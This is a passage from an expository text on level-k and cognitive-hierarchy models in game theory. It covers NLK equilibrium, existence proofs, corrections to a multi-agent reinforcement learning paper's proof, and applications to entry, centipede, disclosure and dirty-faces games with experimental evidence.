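### Facing an equal: the NLK model

Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, allow players to believe that an opponent may be as sophisticated as they are. In their NLK model, a player expects a naive opponent, who follows a fixed rule, with probability λ, and another NLK player with probability 1 − λ. Let σ⁰ be the naive strategies. In a simultaneous game, σ* is an NLK equilibrium if, for each player i, the strategy σᵢ = σ*ᵢ maximises

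λ · uᵢ(σᵢ, σ⁰₋ᵢ) + (1 − λ) · uᵢ(σᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected payoff and the subscript −i refers to everyone else. Since σ* appears both as the choice and as the prediction, the definition is circular, and existence again depends on a fixed point.

In sequential games, an NLK player uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the opponent is naive, and must choose optimally at every decision point. Levin and Zhang state that an equilibrium exists for every λ from 0 to 1 in finite simultaneous, Bayesian and sequential games. Their appendix solves one of their examples instead of giving a proof, but the result follows quickly from known theorems.

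In a simultaneous game, the expression above can be treated as a new payoff function. Its first term depends only on the player's own strategy, so the new payoffs define an ordinary finite game whose Nash equilibria are exactly the NLK equilibria. By Nash's theorem, at least one exists. The same argument covers Bayesian games if a strategy specifies an action for each type.

Let chance make each player in a sequential game naive with probability λ, independently of the others, and treat naive players' choices as chance moves. If λ is below 1, the resulting game is finite and has perfect recall if the original does, so by the theorem proved earlier, it has a sequential equilibrium. A common prior is possible because naive players' beliefs do not matter and all the other players use the same λ. If λ is 1, NLK players expect only naive opponents, and the recursion applies.

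At λ = 1, the second term of the formula disappears, and NLK players are level-1 players. At λ = 0, the first term disappears, leaving the Nash equilibrium condition. Levin and Zhang also define a hierarchy in which an NLK player of order m expects an opponent of order m − 1 with probability λ and one of order m otherwise. With λ = 1, this gives standard level-m play. For any λ between 0 and 1, one can still solve the orders one at a time, starting from the lowest, but each order needs its own fixed point.

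The entry game shows what happens in between. If naive players choose each action half the time, the equilibrium with the most entry is:

| λ | Strong type enters | Weak type enters | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Above 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These probabilities are for NLK players only. Naive incumbents yield half the time, so NLK incumbents must yield more often to keep the overall probability at 2/3, where the weak type is indifferent. Above λ = 2/3, they can no longer yield often enough to do this, and the only equilibrium is level-1 play.

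For λ between 0 and 2/3, there are two more equilibria. In one, no NLK player enters, and player 2 fights and assigns probability 2/3 to "weak". In the other, the strong type sometimes enters, and player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to "weak". As λ goes to zero, the three equilibria converge to the same three limits as in the perturbed entry game with equal minimums. Naive players have the same effect here as trembles because they make both types enter equally often. At λ = 0, all the other equilibria without entry exist again.

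An NLK player may also want an opponent to mistake them for a naive one. In Levin and Zhang's version of the centipede game, the player who ends the game takes 80% of the pot and leaves the rest to the other, and each pass doubles the pot. The player who moves first considers what to do on their nth turn. After n − 1 passes, if an NLK opponent would have passed every time so far, the probability that the opponent is naive is

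λ(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ / [λ(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − λ)]

If an NLK opponent would take the pot next, the first player should pass only if this probability is above 2/7. With six turns in total, the probability is above 2/7 on the first player's last turn only if λ is above 8/13 (about 0.615). Both players then behave like level-1 players.

For smaller λ, the first player would want to take the pot on turn 5, so an NLK opponent would want to take it on turn 4. But if NLK opponents always did so, a pass on turn 4 would prove that the opponent was naive, and the first player would pass on turn 5. An NLK opponent would then gain by passing on turn 4 to look naive. The equilibrium therefore requires randomisation. At λ = 1/2, an NLK opponent takes the pot on turn 4 with probability 0.375, so that after a pass the probability that the opponent is naive is exactly 2/7.

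Kreps, Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the same mechanism in 1982 to explain cooperation and deterrence in repeated games. They needed only a very small probability of an opponent who follows a fixed rule, but they had to choose a suitable rule for each game. The NLK model uses one naive rule for many games and usually a much larger λ.

### An existence proof from machine learning

Level-based reasoning is also used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting. In *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, Wen, Yang and Wang propose agents that respond either to the level just below their own or to a mixture of all lower levels. The published 2020 version still includes a claimed proof that a PBE exists in this framework. It follows the same plan as the finite proof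 given earlier (1/m-bounded strategies, a limit and a contradiction), but it contains several errors.

The definition of sequential rationality has two problems. First, the payoff term does not depend on the opponent's level, so beliefs about levels would not affect any decision. Adding the missing subscript fixes this. Second, the definition multiplies each level's posterior probability by its prior probability, which the posterior already includes.

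Counting the prior twice can change what a player does. Suppose a level-2 player 2 in the entry game has a prior of 0.6 on level 0 and 0.4 on level 1. After In, the correct belief in "weak", which uses the posterior alone, is 6/13, or about 0.46, so player 2 yields. Counting the prior twice raises this belief to about 0.51, so player 2 fights.

The remaining errors are in the proof itself. Here c is the gain from the supposed profitable deviation:

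| Step | What the proof does | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed game | Assumes that an equilibrium exists for each m | Prove it with Kakutani's theorem |
| Limit | Treats the whole sequence as convergent | Choose a subsequence along which strategies and beliefs converge |
| Beliefs in the limit | Recomputes them from the limiting strategies, which can give 0/0 | Use the limit of the beliefs |
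| Main inequality | Concludes that the deviation's payoff is at least itself plus c/2 | Compare it with the payoff of the perturbed equilibrium |
| Loss from the minimums | Compares the wrong pair of strategies | Compare the deviation with a nearby 1/m-bounded strategy |
| Contradiction | Contradicts the claim that the proof has just assumed to be false | Contradict the equilibrium condition of the perturbed game |

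All of these can be fixed. The first omission is the most serious, because proving that the perturbed equilibria exist requires a fixed-point theorem. The impossible inequality is probably a copying error, since the steps before it lead directly to the correct version.

With these corrections, the theorem holds for finite games with perfect recall, finitely many levels and a level-0 rule that gives every action positive probability. It doesn't need a common prior. Kakutani's theorem requires only that each agent's payoff be linear in its own choice and continuous in the others' choices, so each agent can calculate its payoff from its own prior.

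The appendix, however, lets a level-k player's prior include level k itself. Both kinds of agent in the main text consider only lower levels, so recursion already proves existence for them. The theorem also has little bearing on the trained programs, because Wen and colleagues train policies towards making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. This resembles McKelvey and Palfrey's logit model more than exact best response.

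### Which level gets all the weight?

In a remark after the proof, Wen and colleagues write that when λₖ, the prior probability of level k, equals 1, the policy is a level-k strategy and "coincides with Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium". Whether this is true depends on what that probability refers to.

| Meaning of "weight one" | What the players do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A level-k player is certain that the opponent is also level-k | Each best responds to the other's actual strategy | An equilibrium of the original game, but not standard level-k reasoning |
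| A level-k player is certain that the opponent is level k−1 | Each best responds to the strategy one level down | Standard level-k reasoning, and a PBE of the enlarged game |
| All players are in fact level-k, but expect level k−1 | The same as in the previous case | The players are wrong about each other, and their strategies need not be an equilibrium of the original game |

The appendix's definitions support the first meaning. With all the weight on level k, the lower levels, including the level-0 rule, have no influence. If the beliefs also satisfy the usual conditions, the result is a PBE of the original game, but nothing about it is specific to level k. The term "level-k strategy" fits the other two cases.

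When both players in the entry game are level-1, a strong entrant enters and the incumbent fights, so the entrant gets −1/2 instead of the 0 it would get by staying out. Their strategies are therefore not an equilibrium of the original game. Level-k strategies can be an equilibrium of that game under further conditions, which do not include λₖ = 1.

The notation may have contributed to the confusion. In the NLK model, λ is the weight on a less sophisticated opponent, so λ = 1 gives level-k play. Here, λₖ is the weight on an equally sophisticated opponent, so λₖ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0 in the NLK model.

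### Limited reasoning or limited beliefs

Players in the enlarged game could reason without limit, but a level-k player needs at most k steps because they believe all opponents are at lower levels. Liu formalizes this for two-player games by treating the level as only a label that determines a player's beliefs about the opponent's level. All players are rational, and this is common belief, meaning that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The restrictions on beliefs are also common belief.

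The repeated removal that defines rationalisable actions also finds the possible choices here, if only the permitted beliefs are allowed. Liu proves that a level-k player's possible choices do not change after round k, and sometimes fewer rounds are enough. In the guessing game with two players and p = 2/3, the lower number always wins, so one round of removal leaves 0 as the only choice for players at level 1 and above.

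The surviving actions are exactly those of the cognitive hierarchy in generic simultaneous games, which exclude special cases such as games with ties. In one of Liu's examples, two actions are equally good for a level-1 player 2. The cognitive hierarchy assumes that player 2 picks each half the time, which leaves a level-2 player 1 with one best action. Without this assumption, player 1 may be certain that player 2 picks a particular one of the two, and a second action can then also be optimal for player 1. With the example's payoffs, this requires level-1 players to be at least four times as common as level-0 players.

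A similar result connects Lin and Palfrey's dynamic version with common strong belief in rationality, in which players keep believing that their opponents are rational as long as the observed moves allow it. NLK equilibria, by contrast, are only some of the outcomes compatible with common belief in rationality, even in generic games, because NLK players must also correctly predict the choices of others at their own level.

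In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) develop the approach for simultaneous games. They argue that levels estimated from experiments may reflect people's beliefs about their opponents instead of limits on their reasoning. Their weakest version, downward rationalizability, lets a level-k player hold any belief about how likely each lower level is. If the level-0 rule is also unspecified, a player at any level may choose any action that is a best response to some belief about the opponent's action. A high level then restricts behaviour no more than level 1 does, since even a level-10 player may be certain of facing a level-0 opponent.

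Excluding level 0 from the beliefs of players above level 1 makes a difference only in fairly large games. Liu and Ziegler (2026), in *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability*, prove that a rationalisable action can be impossible at every level above 1, whatever the level-0 rule, only if each player has at least four actions and the two have at least nine in total. In their example, with five and four actions, two of player 1's actions are optimal only if player 1 believes player 2 might choose either of two particular actions. No level-0 rule leads player 2 to use both of these at positive levels, so player 1 never has a reason to choose either of those two actions of their own above level 1.

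Players who cannot reason beyond a certain depth need a different model. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which Ann can think about what Bob believes about the state of the world, but not about what Bob believes she believes. Suppose two types of Bob differ only in their beliefs about Ann's beliefs and act differently. Ann cannot assign separate probabilities to them, so she cannot calculate her expected payoff, and Bob's strategy cannot be part of an equilibrium. Ordinary Harsanyi types have no such limit. Kets proves that a suitable set of them reproduces every equilibrium among players of finite depth, but that any such set also produces extra equilibria in some games.

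## When level-k strategies are an equilibrium of the original game

Suppose that levels k and k+1 play the same strategies in standard level-k reasoning, so that σᵏ⁺¹ = σᵏ. Since level-(k+1) players best respond to σᵏ, each player's strategy in σᵏ is a best response to the others' strategies in σᵏ, so σᵏ is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Players at level k+1 predict each other's behaviour correctly even though they are wrong about each other's level.

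A PBE also needs beliefs, so let μ be the beliefs that level-(k+1) players hold at their information sets. If their choices are optimal at every information set given μ, and μ follows from σᵏ by Bayes' rule at every information set that σᵏ reaches, then (σᵏ, μ) is a weak PBE of the original game. For stricter versions of PBE, μ must also meet their conditions at the information sets that σᵏ does not reach. If players at all higher levels interpret unexpected moves and break ties in the same way, they face the same decision problem and make the same choices.

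### Do higher levels stay at an equilibrium?

Wen and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, if agents play pure strategies and a level-k agent reaches a Nash equilibrium, agents at all higher levels play that equilibrium too. The idea goes back to *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004). Suppose the players' level-k strategies form a pure equilibrium. In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-(k+1) player faces a mixture of levels 0 to k−1 and level k. The equilibrium strategy is a best response to levels 0 to k−1, because the level-k player chose it against them, and to level k, because it is an equilibrium strategy. Expected payoffs are linear in the mixture, so the strategy is also a best response to the whole mixture.

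But it may not be the only one. In this game, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and player 1's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| C | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Against random play, A is player 1's best choice and L is player 2's, so level-1 players choose A and L, which is a Nash equilibrium. Against L, however, B is as good as A. If player 1 breaks this tie in favour of B, standard level-k reasoning gives:

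| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | L |
| 2 | B | L |
| 3 | B | R |
| 4 | A | R |
| 5 | A | L |

The same four pairs then repeat forever. Randomising equally between A and B gives a similar cycle. Wen and colleagues' proof does not consider ties. For standard level-k, the proposition holds if each equilibrium strategy is the unique best response to the others. Wen and colleagues report that higher-level agents soon followed level-1 agents to the equilibrium of a two-player guessing game, but best responses in that game are unique, so it could not reveal the problem with ties.

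The cognitive hierarchy model requires a weaker condition. If the equilibrium strategy is the unique best response to the mixture of levels below k, it is also the unique best response to the mixture that includes level k. In the example, a level-2 player 1 chooses A because a level-0 opponent might still play R.

Schipper and Zhou define level k as a set of possible actions, so they don't have to choose between tied actions. An equilibrium that is possible at level k then remains possible at every higher level, but other actions may be possible too.

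The proposition also requires all players to reach the equilibrium at the same level. Lin and Palfrey give a sequential game in which player 1 takes the first step of the subgame-perfect path at level 1, leaves it at level 2, and returns at level 3. At level 1, player 1 takes the step because a random opponent might continue along the path. Level-1 opponents would not continue, so player 1 does not take the step at level 2. Level-2 opponents would, but player 1 takes that into account only at level 3 and above.

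### Games with one rationalisable outcome

In some games, players at high enough levels choose the equilibrium actions whatever the level-0 rule. Schipper and Zhou prove that every level-k action in a simultaneous game survives k rounds of removing actions that are not a best response to any belief about opponents' remaining actions. If only one action per player survives m rounds, every player at level m or higher chooses that action.

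In *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020) give an example in which two players each choose a whole number from 1 to X. The best response to any number above 1 is the number just below it, and the best response to 1 is 1. Suppose X is 10 and level-1 players are certain that their opponent will choose 5. They choose 4, level-2 players choose 3, level-3 players choose 2, and players at all higher levels choose 1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose 1. Each round of removal eliminates the highest remaining number, so players at level 9 or above choose 1 whatever the level-0 rule is.

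### Games without hidden information

A similar result holds for finite sequential games in which players see every earlier move. Backward induction solves such a game by finding the best action at the last decision points, then at the ones before them, and so on. We assume there are no ties, so backward induction gives a unique action everywhere. We also assume that a level-k player treats opponents as level-(k−1) after every possible history, as in Ho and Su's model. Schipper and Zhou call this backward level-k thinking.

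A player at level k ≥ 1 chooses the backward-induction action at any decision point from which every path to the end of the game has at most k player moves, including the move at that point.

1. If one move remains, no opponent moves afterwards. A player at any level from 1 upwards picks the best action, which is the backward-induction action.
2. Suppose the claim holds for level k−1, and take a point where a level-k player moves and at most k moves remain. After any action, at most k−1 moves remain, so level-(k−1) opponents follow the backward-induction solution from there.
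3. The player may also move again later. Working back from the last of these moves, the player's best choice at each is the backward-induction action, because the opponents follow that solution.
4. Every action at the original point therefore has the same value as in backward induction, so the player chooses the same one.

If no path contains more than D player moves, players at level D and above play the subgame-perfect equilibrium everywhere. In the game with Stop and Go, D is 3, and with fixed beliefs, play reached the equilibrium at level 3. The level-0 rule may affect how players below level D play, but it does not affect play at level D or above.

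Ties do not affect this result if every level breaks them in the same way. The level-k player then faces the same continuation and the same tied actions as in backward induction, and so makes the same choice. The assumption about beliefs is essential, since strategies in the game with Stop and Go never reached the game's equilibrium under strong level-k thinking or the dynamic cognitive hierarchy.

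### The centipede game

Levin and Zhang work out how many levels are needed in their centipede game, which has 2N moves and a pot that doubles with each pass. In the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players stop at every turn.

A level-1 second player stops at the last move. A level-1 first player, however, passes even on their own last turn. Stopping there pays 0.8 of the current pot. After a pass, a random opponent stops half the time, leaving the first player 0.4 of the current pot, and passes half the time, leaving 3.2. The average is 1.8. A level-2 first player expects the opponent to stop, so passing is worth only 0.4, and stopping is better. With six moves, the levels are:

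| Level | First player stops from move | Second player stops from move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |

In general, the first player needs level 2N to stop everywhere and the second needs level 2N − 1. These levels equal the number of moves left at each player's first turn, so the bound in the proof cannot be lowered. In a game with 100 moves, two level-20 players would pass until near the end, because each level extends the backward induction by only one move.

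In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, no level may be high enough. Lin and Palfrey study a centipede game with 2S moves, where the players start with payoffs of 1 and 0 for stopping, and each pass adds c to both the larger and the smaller payoff. They assume that c is between 1/3 and 1. Some level of the first player stops at the second-to-last move if and only if the share of level-0 players is below

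2^S / [2^S + (3c − 1)/(1 − c)]

With six moves and c = 0.9, this is 8/25, or 0.32. Passing is then better than stopping if the opponent will pass on the last move with probability above about 5%. If at least 32% of players are level-0, even a first player at a very high level believes the probability is above this threshold. All players above level 0 therefore pass until the last move.

### The entry game, level by level

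With hidden information, the outcome can depend on what players believe after an unexpected move. In the entry game with a uniformly random level 0, at level 1 only the strong type of player 1 enters, and player 2 fights. At level 2, neither type enters because player 1 expects a fight, and player 2 yields because she expects only the strong type to enter.

At level 3, player 1 expects player 2 to yield, so both types enter. Player 2 expects nobody to enter, so weak PBE allows any belief after In. Suppose player 2 always responds to unexpected entry in one of two ways, by keeping the prior belief or by concluding that the entrant is strong:

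| Level | If b = 2/3 after unexpected entry | If b = 0 after unexpected entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only strong enters, Fight | Only strong enters, Fight |
| 2 | Neither enters, Yield | Neither enters, Yield |
| 3 | Both enter, Fight | Both enter, Yield |
| 4 | Neither enters, Fight | Both enter, Fight |
| 5 | Neither enters, Fight | Neither enters, Fight |
| 6 | Neither enters, Fight | Neither enters, Yield |
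| 7 | Neither enters, Fight | Both enter, Yield |

With the prior belief, the strategies settle at level 4 and form a PBE together with the belief of 2/3. If the belief is instead in "strong", the four profiles from levels 3 to 6 repeat forever.

Level 5 in the last column is another counterexample to Wen and colleagues' proposition. Its strategies are a Nash equilibrium, and they are part of a PBE if b is at least 1/2. But level-6 players do not hold that belief, so they deviate from the equilibrium. Before the game starts, Fight and Yield give the same expected payoff to a player 2 who expects no entry, and the off-path belief determines which one player 2 chooses.

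Under Schipper and Zhou's strong level-k thinking, strategies also stop changing as the level rises. A level-3 player 2 yields, as before. A level-4 player 2 expects a level-3 opponent of either type to enter, and therefore fights. From level 5, neither type enters. From level 6, player 2 attributes any entry to a level-4 opponent, and both types enter at that level, so b is 2/3 and player 2 continues to fight.

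### Level 0 as a tremble

A small change to the model selects the prior belief. Let a player at level 2 or above believe that the opponent is level 0 with probability ε and one level down otherwise. If the lower-level player 1 never enters, only a level-0 player 1 can have done so. Both types of level-0 player enter equally often, so

b = (2/3)(ε/2) / [(1/3)(ε/2) + (2/3)(ε/2)] = 2/3

The ε cancels, so the belief stays at 2/3 as ε goes to zero. Nothing else in the b = 2/3 column changes if ε is below 2/3. For instance, player 1 expects a level-1 player 2 to yield with probability ε/2 instead of 0, which is still below the 1/3 that the strong type needs.

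Equal minimum probabilities gave the same belief in the perturbed entry game. Camerer and colleagues point out that a randomising level 0 also tests every threat. If player 2 gets −1 from fighting a weak entrant, player 2 yields from level 1 upwards and both types enter from level 2 upwards, as in the only equilibrium.

In the original game, the threat to fight survives only because of the particular level-0 rule. If a level-0 strong type enters with probability 0.8 and a level-0 weak type with probability 0.2, the belief after unexpected entry is 1/3, player 2 yields, and play cycles through the four profiles from level 2 onwards. All the limits without entry also disappeared in the perturbed game when the weak type's minimum was a quarter of the strong type's.

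Level-k play cannot produce the equilibrium with entry, the only one that passes Dilmé's stability test, under either rule. That equilibrium requires player 2 to yield with probability 2/3, but above level 0, a player 2 who randomises equally when indifferent can yield only with probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

### Disclosing quality

Level-k reasoning works better when a seller can prove the quality of a product. Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/4, and only the seller knows it. The seller can either disclose the quality and sell at a price equal to it, or stay silent. If the seller stays silent, the buyer offers a price of 1, 1.5, 2, ..., or 4. The seller wants a high price, and the buyer loses the square of the difference between price and quality, so the buyer's best offer is the expected quality.

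In equilibrium, qualities 2, 3 and 4 disclose, and the buyer offers 1 after silence. If several qualities stayed silent, the best of them would be worth more than the average and would do better to disclose. Level-k players go through this argument in stages:

| Level | Qualities that stay silent | Buyer's offer after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each of the four, half the time | 2.5 on average |
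| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and above | 1, half the time | 1 |

Play reaches the equilibrium at level 4. With eight equally likely qualities, it would do so at level 6, because every two levels halve the number of undisclosed qualities. In the centipede game, each extra move raises the required level by one.

From level 5, a seller of quality 1 is indifferent between silence and disclosure. If the seller randomises equally, the buyer can still infer from silence that the quality is 1. But if the seller always disclosed when indifferent, a level-6 buyer would not expect silence. A buyer who then reverted to the prior would offer 2.5, and the process would start again.

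A small weight on level 0 prevents this. A seller of quality 1 then strictly prefers silence, because the buyer might be level 0 and a level-0 buyer offers 2.5 on average. Silence therefore stays on the path, and if the weight is small enough, the buyer's best offer is still 1.

### Dirty faces

In the dirty-faces game, players must draw conclusions from what others do not do. In the two-player version that Lin studies, each face is independently dirty with probability p. Players see each other's face but not their own, and a public announcement tells them if at least one face is dirty. In each period, both players simultaneously choose to wait or to claim that their own face is dirty. The game ends after any period with a claim, or after period T.

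The payoff is α for a correct claim, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for waiting. Players discount later payoffs by a factor δ per period. Lin assumes pα < 1 − p, so a player who knows only the prior should not claim.

After an announcement, the equilibrium is unique. A player who sees a clean face knows their own is dirty and claims in period 1. A player who sees a dirty face waits in period 1, then claims in period 2 if the other player also waited, because the other player would have claimed on seeing a clean face.

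Plain level-k reasoning reaches this equilibrium quickly:

- At level 1, a player who sees a clean face claims at once. A player who sees a dirty face learns nothing from a random opponent and never claims.
- At level 2, a player who sees a dirty face expects a level-1 opponent to claim at once if the player's own face is clean. If the opponent waits, the player is certain of having a dirty face and claims in period 2.

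In two-period games, players at level 2 and above play the equilibrium exactly. In longer games, they do so only if players who have become certain also remain so when an opponent unexpectedly waits again.

In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player cannot be certain. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of level-0 and level-1 players, and suppose the player sees a dirty face and the opponent waits in period 1. A level-0 opponent waits half the time regardless of what they see. A level-1 opponent waits only if the player's face is dirty. There are three ways to reach period 2:

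- The player's face is dirty and the opponent is level 0, with weight p · p₀/2.
- The player's face is dirty and the opponent is level 1, with weight p · p₁.
- The player's face is clean and the opponent is level 0, with weight (1 − p) · p₀/2.

Bayes' rule divides the first two weights by the sum of all three:

P(dirty) = p(p₀/2 + p₁) / (p₀/2 + p · p₁)

This is above p but below 1. In period t, p₀/2 becomes p₀/2^(t−1), because a level-0 opponent must have waited t − 1 times. With p = 1/2 and the earlier weights of 0.4 on level 0 and 0.6 on level 1, the probability is 0.80 in period 2, 0.88 in period 3, 0.93 in period 4 and 0.96 in period 5.

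At 0.80, a claim has a positive expected payoff if α is above 1/4. If more periods remain, the player may still prefer to wait for better evidence. For these weights, Lin finds that a level-2 player claims in period 2 only if α is at least (2 − δ)/(8 − 7δ), which is about 0.65 when δ is 0.9. But in equilibrium, neither α nor δ affects when players claim.

Higher levels never claim later than lower ones, but some doubt remains at every level. With the Poisson shares used earlier, even a player at a very high level believes in period 2 that the probability of having a dirty face is only about 0.89. If period 2 is the last period, the player claims only if α is at least about 0.13. This threshold goes to zero as the share of level-0 players goes to zero.

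### When levels never settle

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern described Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. Holmes wants to get off at a different station from Moriarty, and each further step of reasoning changes where he should get off. Schipper and Zhou quote the passage as an early account of iterated reasoning.

The game of chicken shows how level-k reasoning can alternate even when pure equilibria exist. Levin and Zhang use these payoffs:

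| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 30, 30 | 20, 70 |
| Hawk | 70, 20 | 0, 0 |

Hawk is the best response to a random opponent, Dove is the best response to Hawk, and Hawk is the best response to Dove. Odd levels therefore choose Hawk and even levels choose Dove. Two players at the same level always make the same choice, so they play neither of the two pure equilibria, in which one player chooses Hawk and the other Dove. A level-1 player and a level-2 player do play one of these equilibria. The level-2 player predicts the opponent correctly, while the level-1 player wrongly expects random play but chooses Hawk, which is also the best response to Dove.

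Camerer and colleagues mention a similar pattern for plain level-k in a game where many firms decide at once whether to enter a market. Firms want to enter only if there is room for all who enter. Firms at odd levels enter when the market has room for more than half of all firms, and firms at even levels enter when it has room for less than half.

If the only equilibrium requires randomisation, level-k players can reach it only through ties. In the coin-hiding game, both players are indifferent against a random opponent and choose each hand with probability 1/2, so they play the equilibrium at every level. This requires exactly symmetric payoffs. Suppose the guesser wins 2 from the hider for finding the coin in the left hand but only 1 for finding it in the right. A level-1 hider then uses the right hand and a level-1 guesser picks the left, and higher levels follow the same four-step cycle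 as in the matching game described earlier. In equilibrium, both players choose the left hand with probability 1/3.

Levin and Zhang discuss a longer cycle in a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each request between $11 and $20 in whole dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets $20 extra. Against a random opponent, asking for $19 earns the most, $21 on average, so level-1 players choose it. Level-2 players ask for $18, and so on down to $11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut $11, so level-10 players ask for $20, and level-11 players ask for $19 again. The equilibrium randomises over requests from $15 to $20. Brandenburger and colleagues' game also rewards undercutting by one, but the best response to the lowest number is to match it, so the sequence of best responses ends at an equilibrium.

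### When high levels settle away from the equilibrium

The condition σᵏ⁺¹ = σᵏ is not enough for an equilibrium in the cognitive hierarchy, because level-(k+1) players do not respond to level k alone. In the entry game with the Poisson shares, at every level from 3 upwards, only the strong type enters and player 2 yields. This is not an equilibrium, because the weak type would want to enter if it were certain that player 2 would yield. However high its level, a weak type expects about a third of opponents to be level-1 players, who always fight, so it never expects player 2 to yield with the probability of 2/3 it needs to enter.

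Camerer and colleagues let the average of the Poisson distribution grow without limit, so that players put nearly all the weight on the level just below their own. Play then converges to any Nash equilibrium reachable by finitely many rounds of removing weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another one is never worse and sometimes better. In other games, play need not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

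Lin and Palfrey's examples show that high-level players can also depart from the subgame-perfect equilibrium when every move is visible. In one game, player 2 can end play for a payoff of 5 or continue and get at most 3. If player 2 continues, player 1 can take a certain 6 or let player 2 move again, which gives player 1 either 10 or 3. A rational player 2 would choose the outcome that gives player 1 3, so player 1 should take the 6. But only a level-0 player 2 would have continued, so player 1 is certain that player 2 moves at random, expects 6.5 from letting player 2 move again, and does so at every level.

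This mistake matters only if player 2 first makes a choice that is worse than another whatever happens next. Lin and Palfrey prove that the probability of reaching a point after such a choice goes to zero as the share of level-0 players goes to zero.

High levels may still avoid the subgame-perfect path, even though that path never contains such a choice. In the earlier example, where player 1 starts by going left or right, the choices just described come after a move to the right. Suppose player 1 now gets at most 3/2 if player 2 returns the move after left. The subgame-perfect path still goes left, and player 2 then ends the game with 3 for player 1 and 4 for player 2.

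A level-1 player 1 goes right because doing so has the higher expected payoff against random play. Player 2 therefore treats anyone who goes left as level 0 and gives the move back, hoping to get 6. Going left is then worth only 3/2 against any opponent above level 0, while going right is worth 2, so every higher level of player 1 also goes right, however rare level-0 players are.

The strategies of the players above level 0 form a Nash equilibrium but not a PBE. If player 1 did go left, player 2 would pass the move back and get 3 against a player 1 above level 0, although ending the game would have given player 2 a payoff of 4. With backward level-k thinking, a level-2 player 2 would still expect a level-1 player 1 after a move to the left and would end the game, and from level 3 upwards player 1 would go left.

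## What experiments show about equilibrium and level-k play

Experimenters have used the dirty-faces and centipede games to compare equilibrium with level-k reasoning because the two predict different choices in these games. In the dirty-faces game, equilibrium play does not depend on the stakes or on whether players decide period by period or plan in advance, but both can affect play in the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model.

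### Learning from a player who waits

Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, used the game to measure how many steps of reasoning people can carry out. A player who sees only clean faces needs one step to conclude that their own face is dirty, and each dirty face they see adds another step. According to Lin, half of Weber's subjects failed at two steps. The subjects were Caltech students, who are unusually good at logic puzzles, so Colin Camerer took the result as a plausible upper bound for most people.

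Bayer and Chan (2007), in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, objected that Weber's game has other equilibria. Weber did not discount later payoffs, so a player who knew their face was dirty lost nothing by delaying a claim, unless someone else ended the game first. Bayer and Chan's own experiment cut payoffs by a fifth each period. Each face was dirty with probability 2/3, a correct claim earned 100 units, and a wrong one cost 400. They had 42 people play in pairs and 48 in groups of three, for 14 rounds with the same partners. The table gives the share of choices that were correct claims at the equilibrium moment:

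| Steps needed | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% of 123 choices | 92% of 48 |
| Two | 62% of 170 | 58% of 60 |
| Three | – | 36% of 56 |

These are shares of choices, not of people, and the later rows include only games that nobody had ended earlier.

Bayer and Chan found evidence that some players deviated because they doubted the others' reasoning. In the two-player game, such doubts were mostly unjustified. Players who saw a clean face failed to claim at once only 6% of the time, while those who saw a dirty face waited 79% of the time. So when a player saw a dirty face and the other player waited, the first player's own face was dirty with probability 0.97, and claiming was profitable if that probability was above 0.8. Waiting again made sense only for a player who thought that at least 40% of players who saw a clean face would fail to claim. A level-1 player thinks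 this because they expect the other player to choose at random.

In *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, however, Grehl and Tutić (2015) had people play with fully rational computer players, and many still failed. They concluded that beliefs about the other players' rationality did not explain the failures at all. This is evidence against interpreting every low level as a belief about opponents, an interpretation that Liu and Ziegler's approach would allow.

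### Three models of the same choices

Lin fitted three models to Bayer and Chan's data, each with one free parameter. For the two cognitive hierarchies, it is the average level in a Poisson distribution. For McKelvey and Palfrey's logit model, also called quantal response, it is the precision of players' choices. In the two-player game, the models predict these probabilities of a claim:

| Other player's face | Period | Equilibrium | Observed | Dynamic hierarchy | Static hierarchy | Quantal response |
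|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 100% | 94% | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| Dirty | 1 | 0% | 21% | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Clean | 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Dirty | 2 | 100% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 59% |

The third row is based on only six choices. Lin compares the models by log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the observed choices. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit. The log-likelihood is −361 for the dynamic hierarchy, −381 for the static one and −368 for quantal response. With three players, the values are −575, −608 and −565. In both games, the dynamic hierarchy fits significantly better than the static one, but the difference between it and quantal response is not statistically significant.

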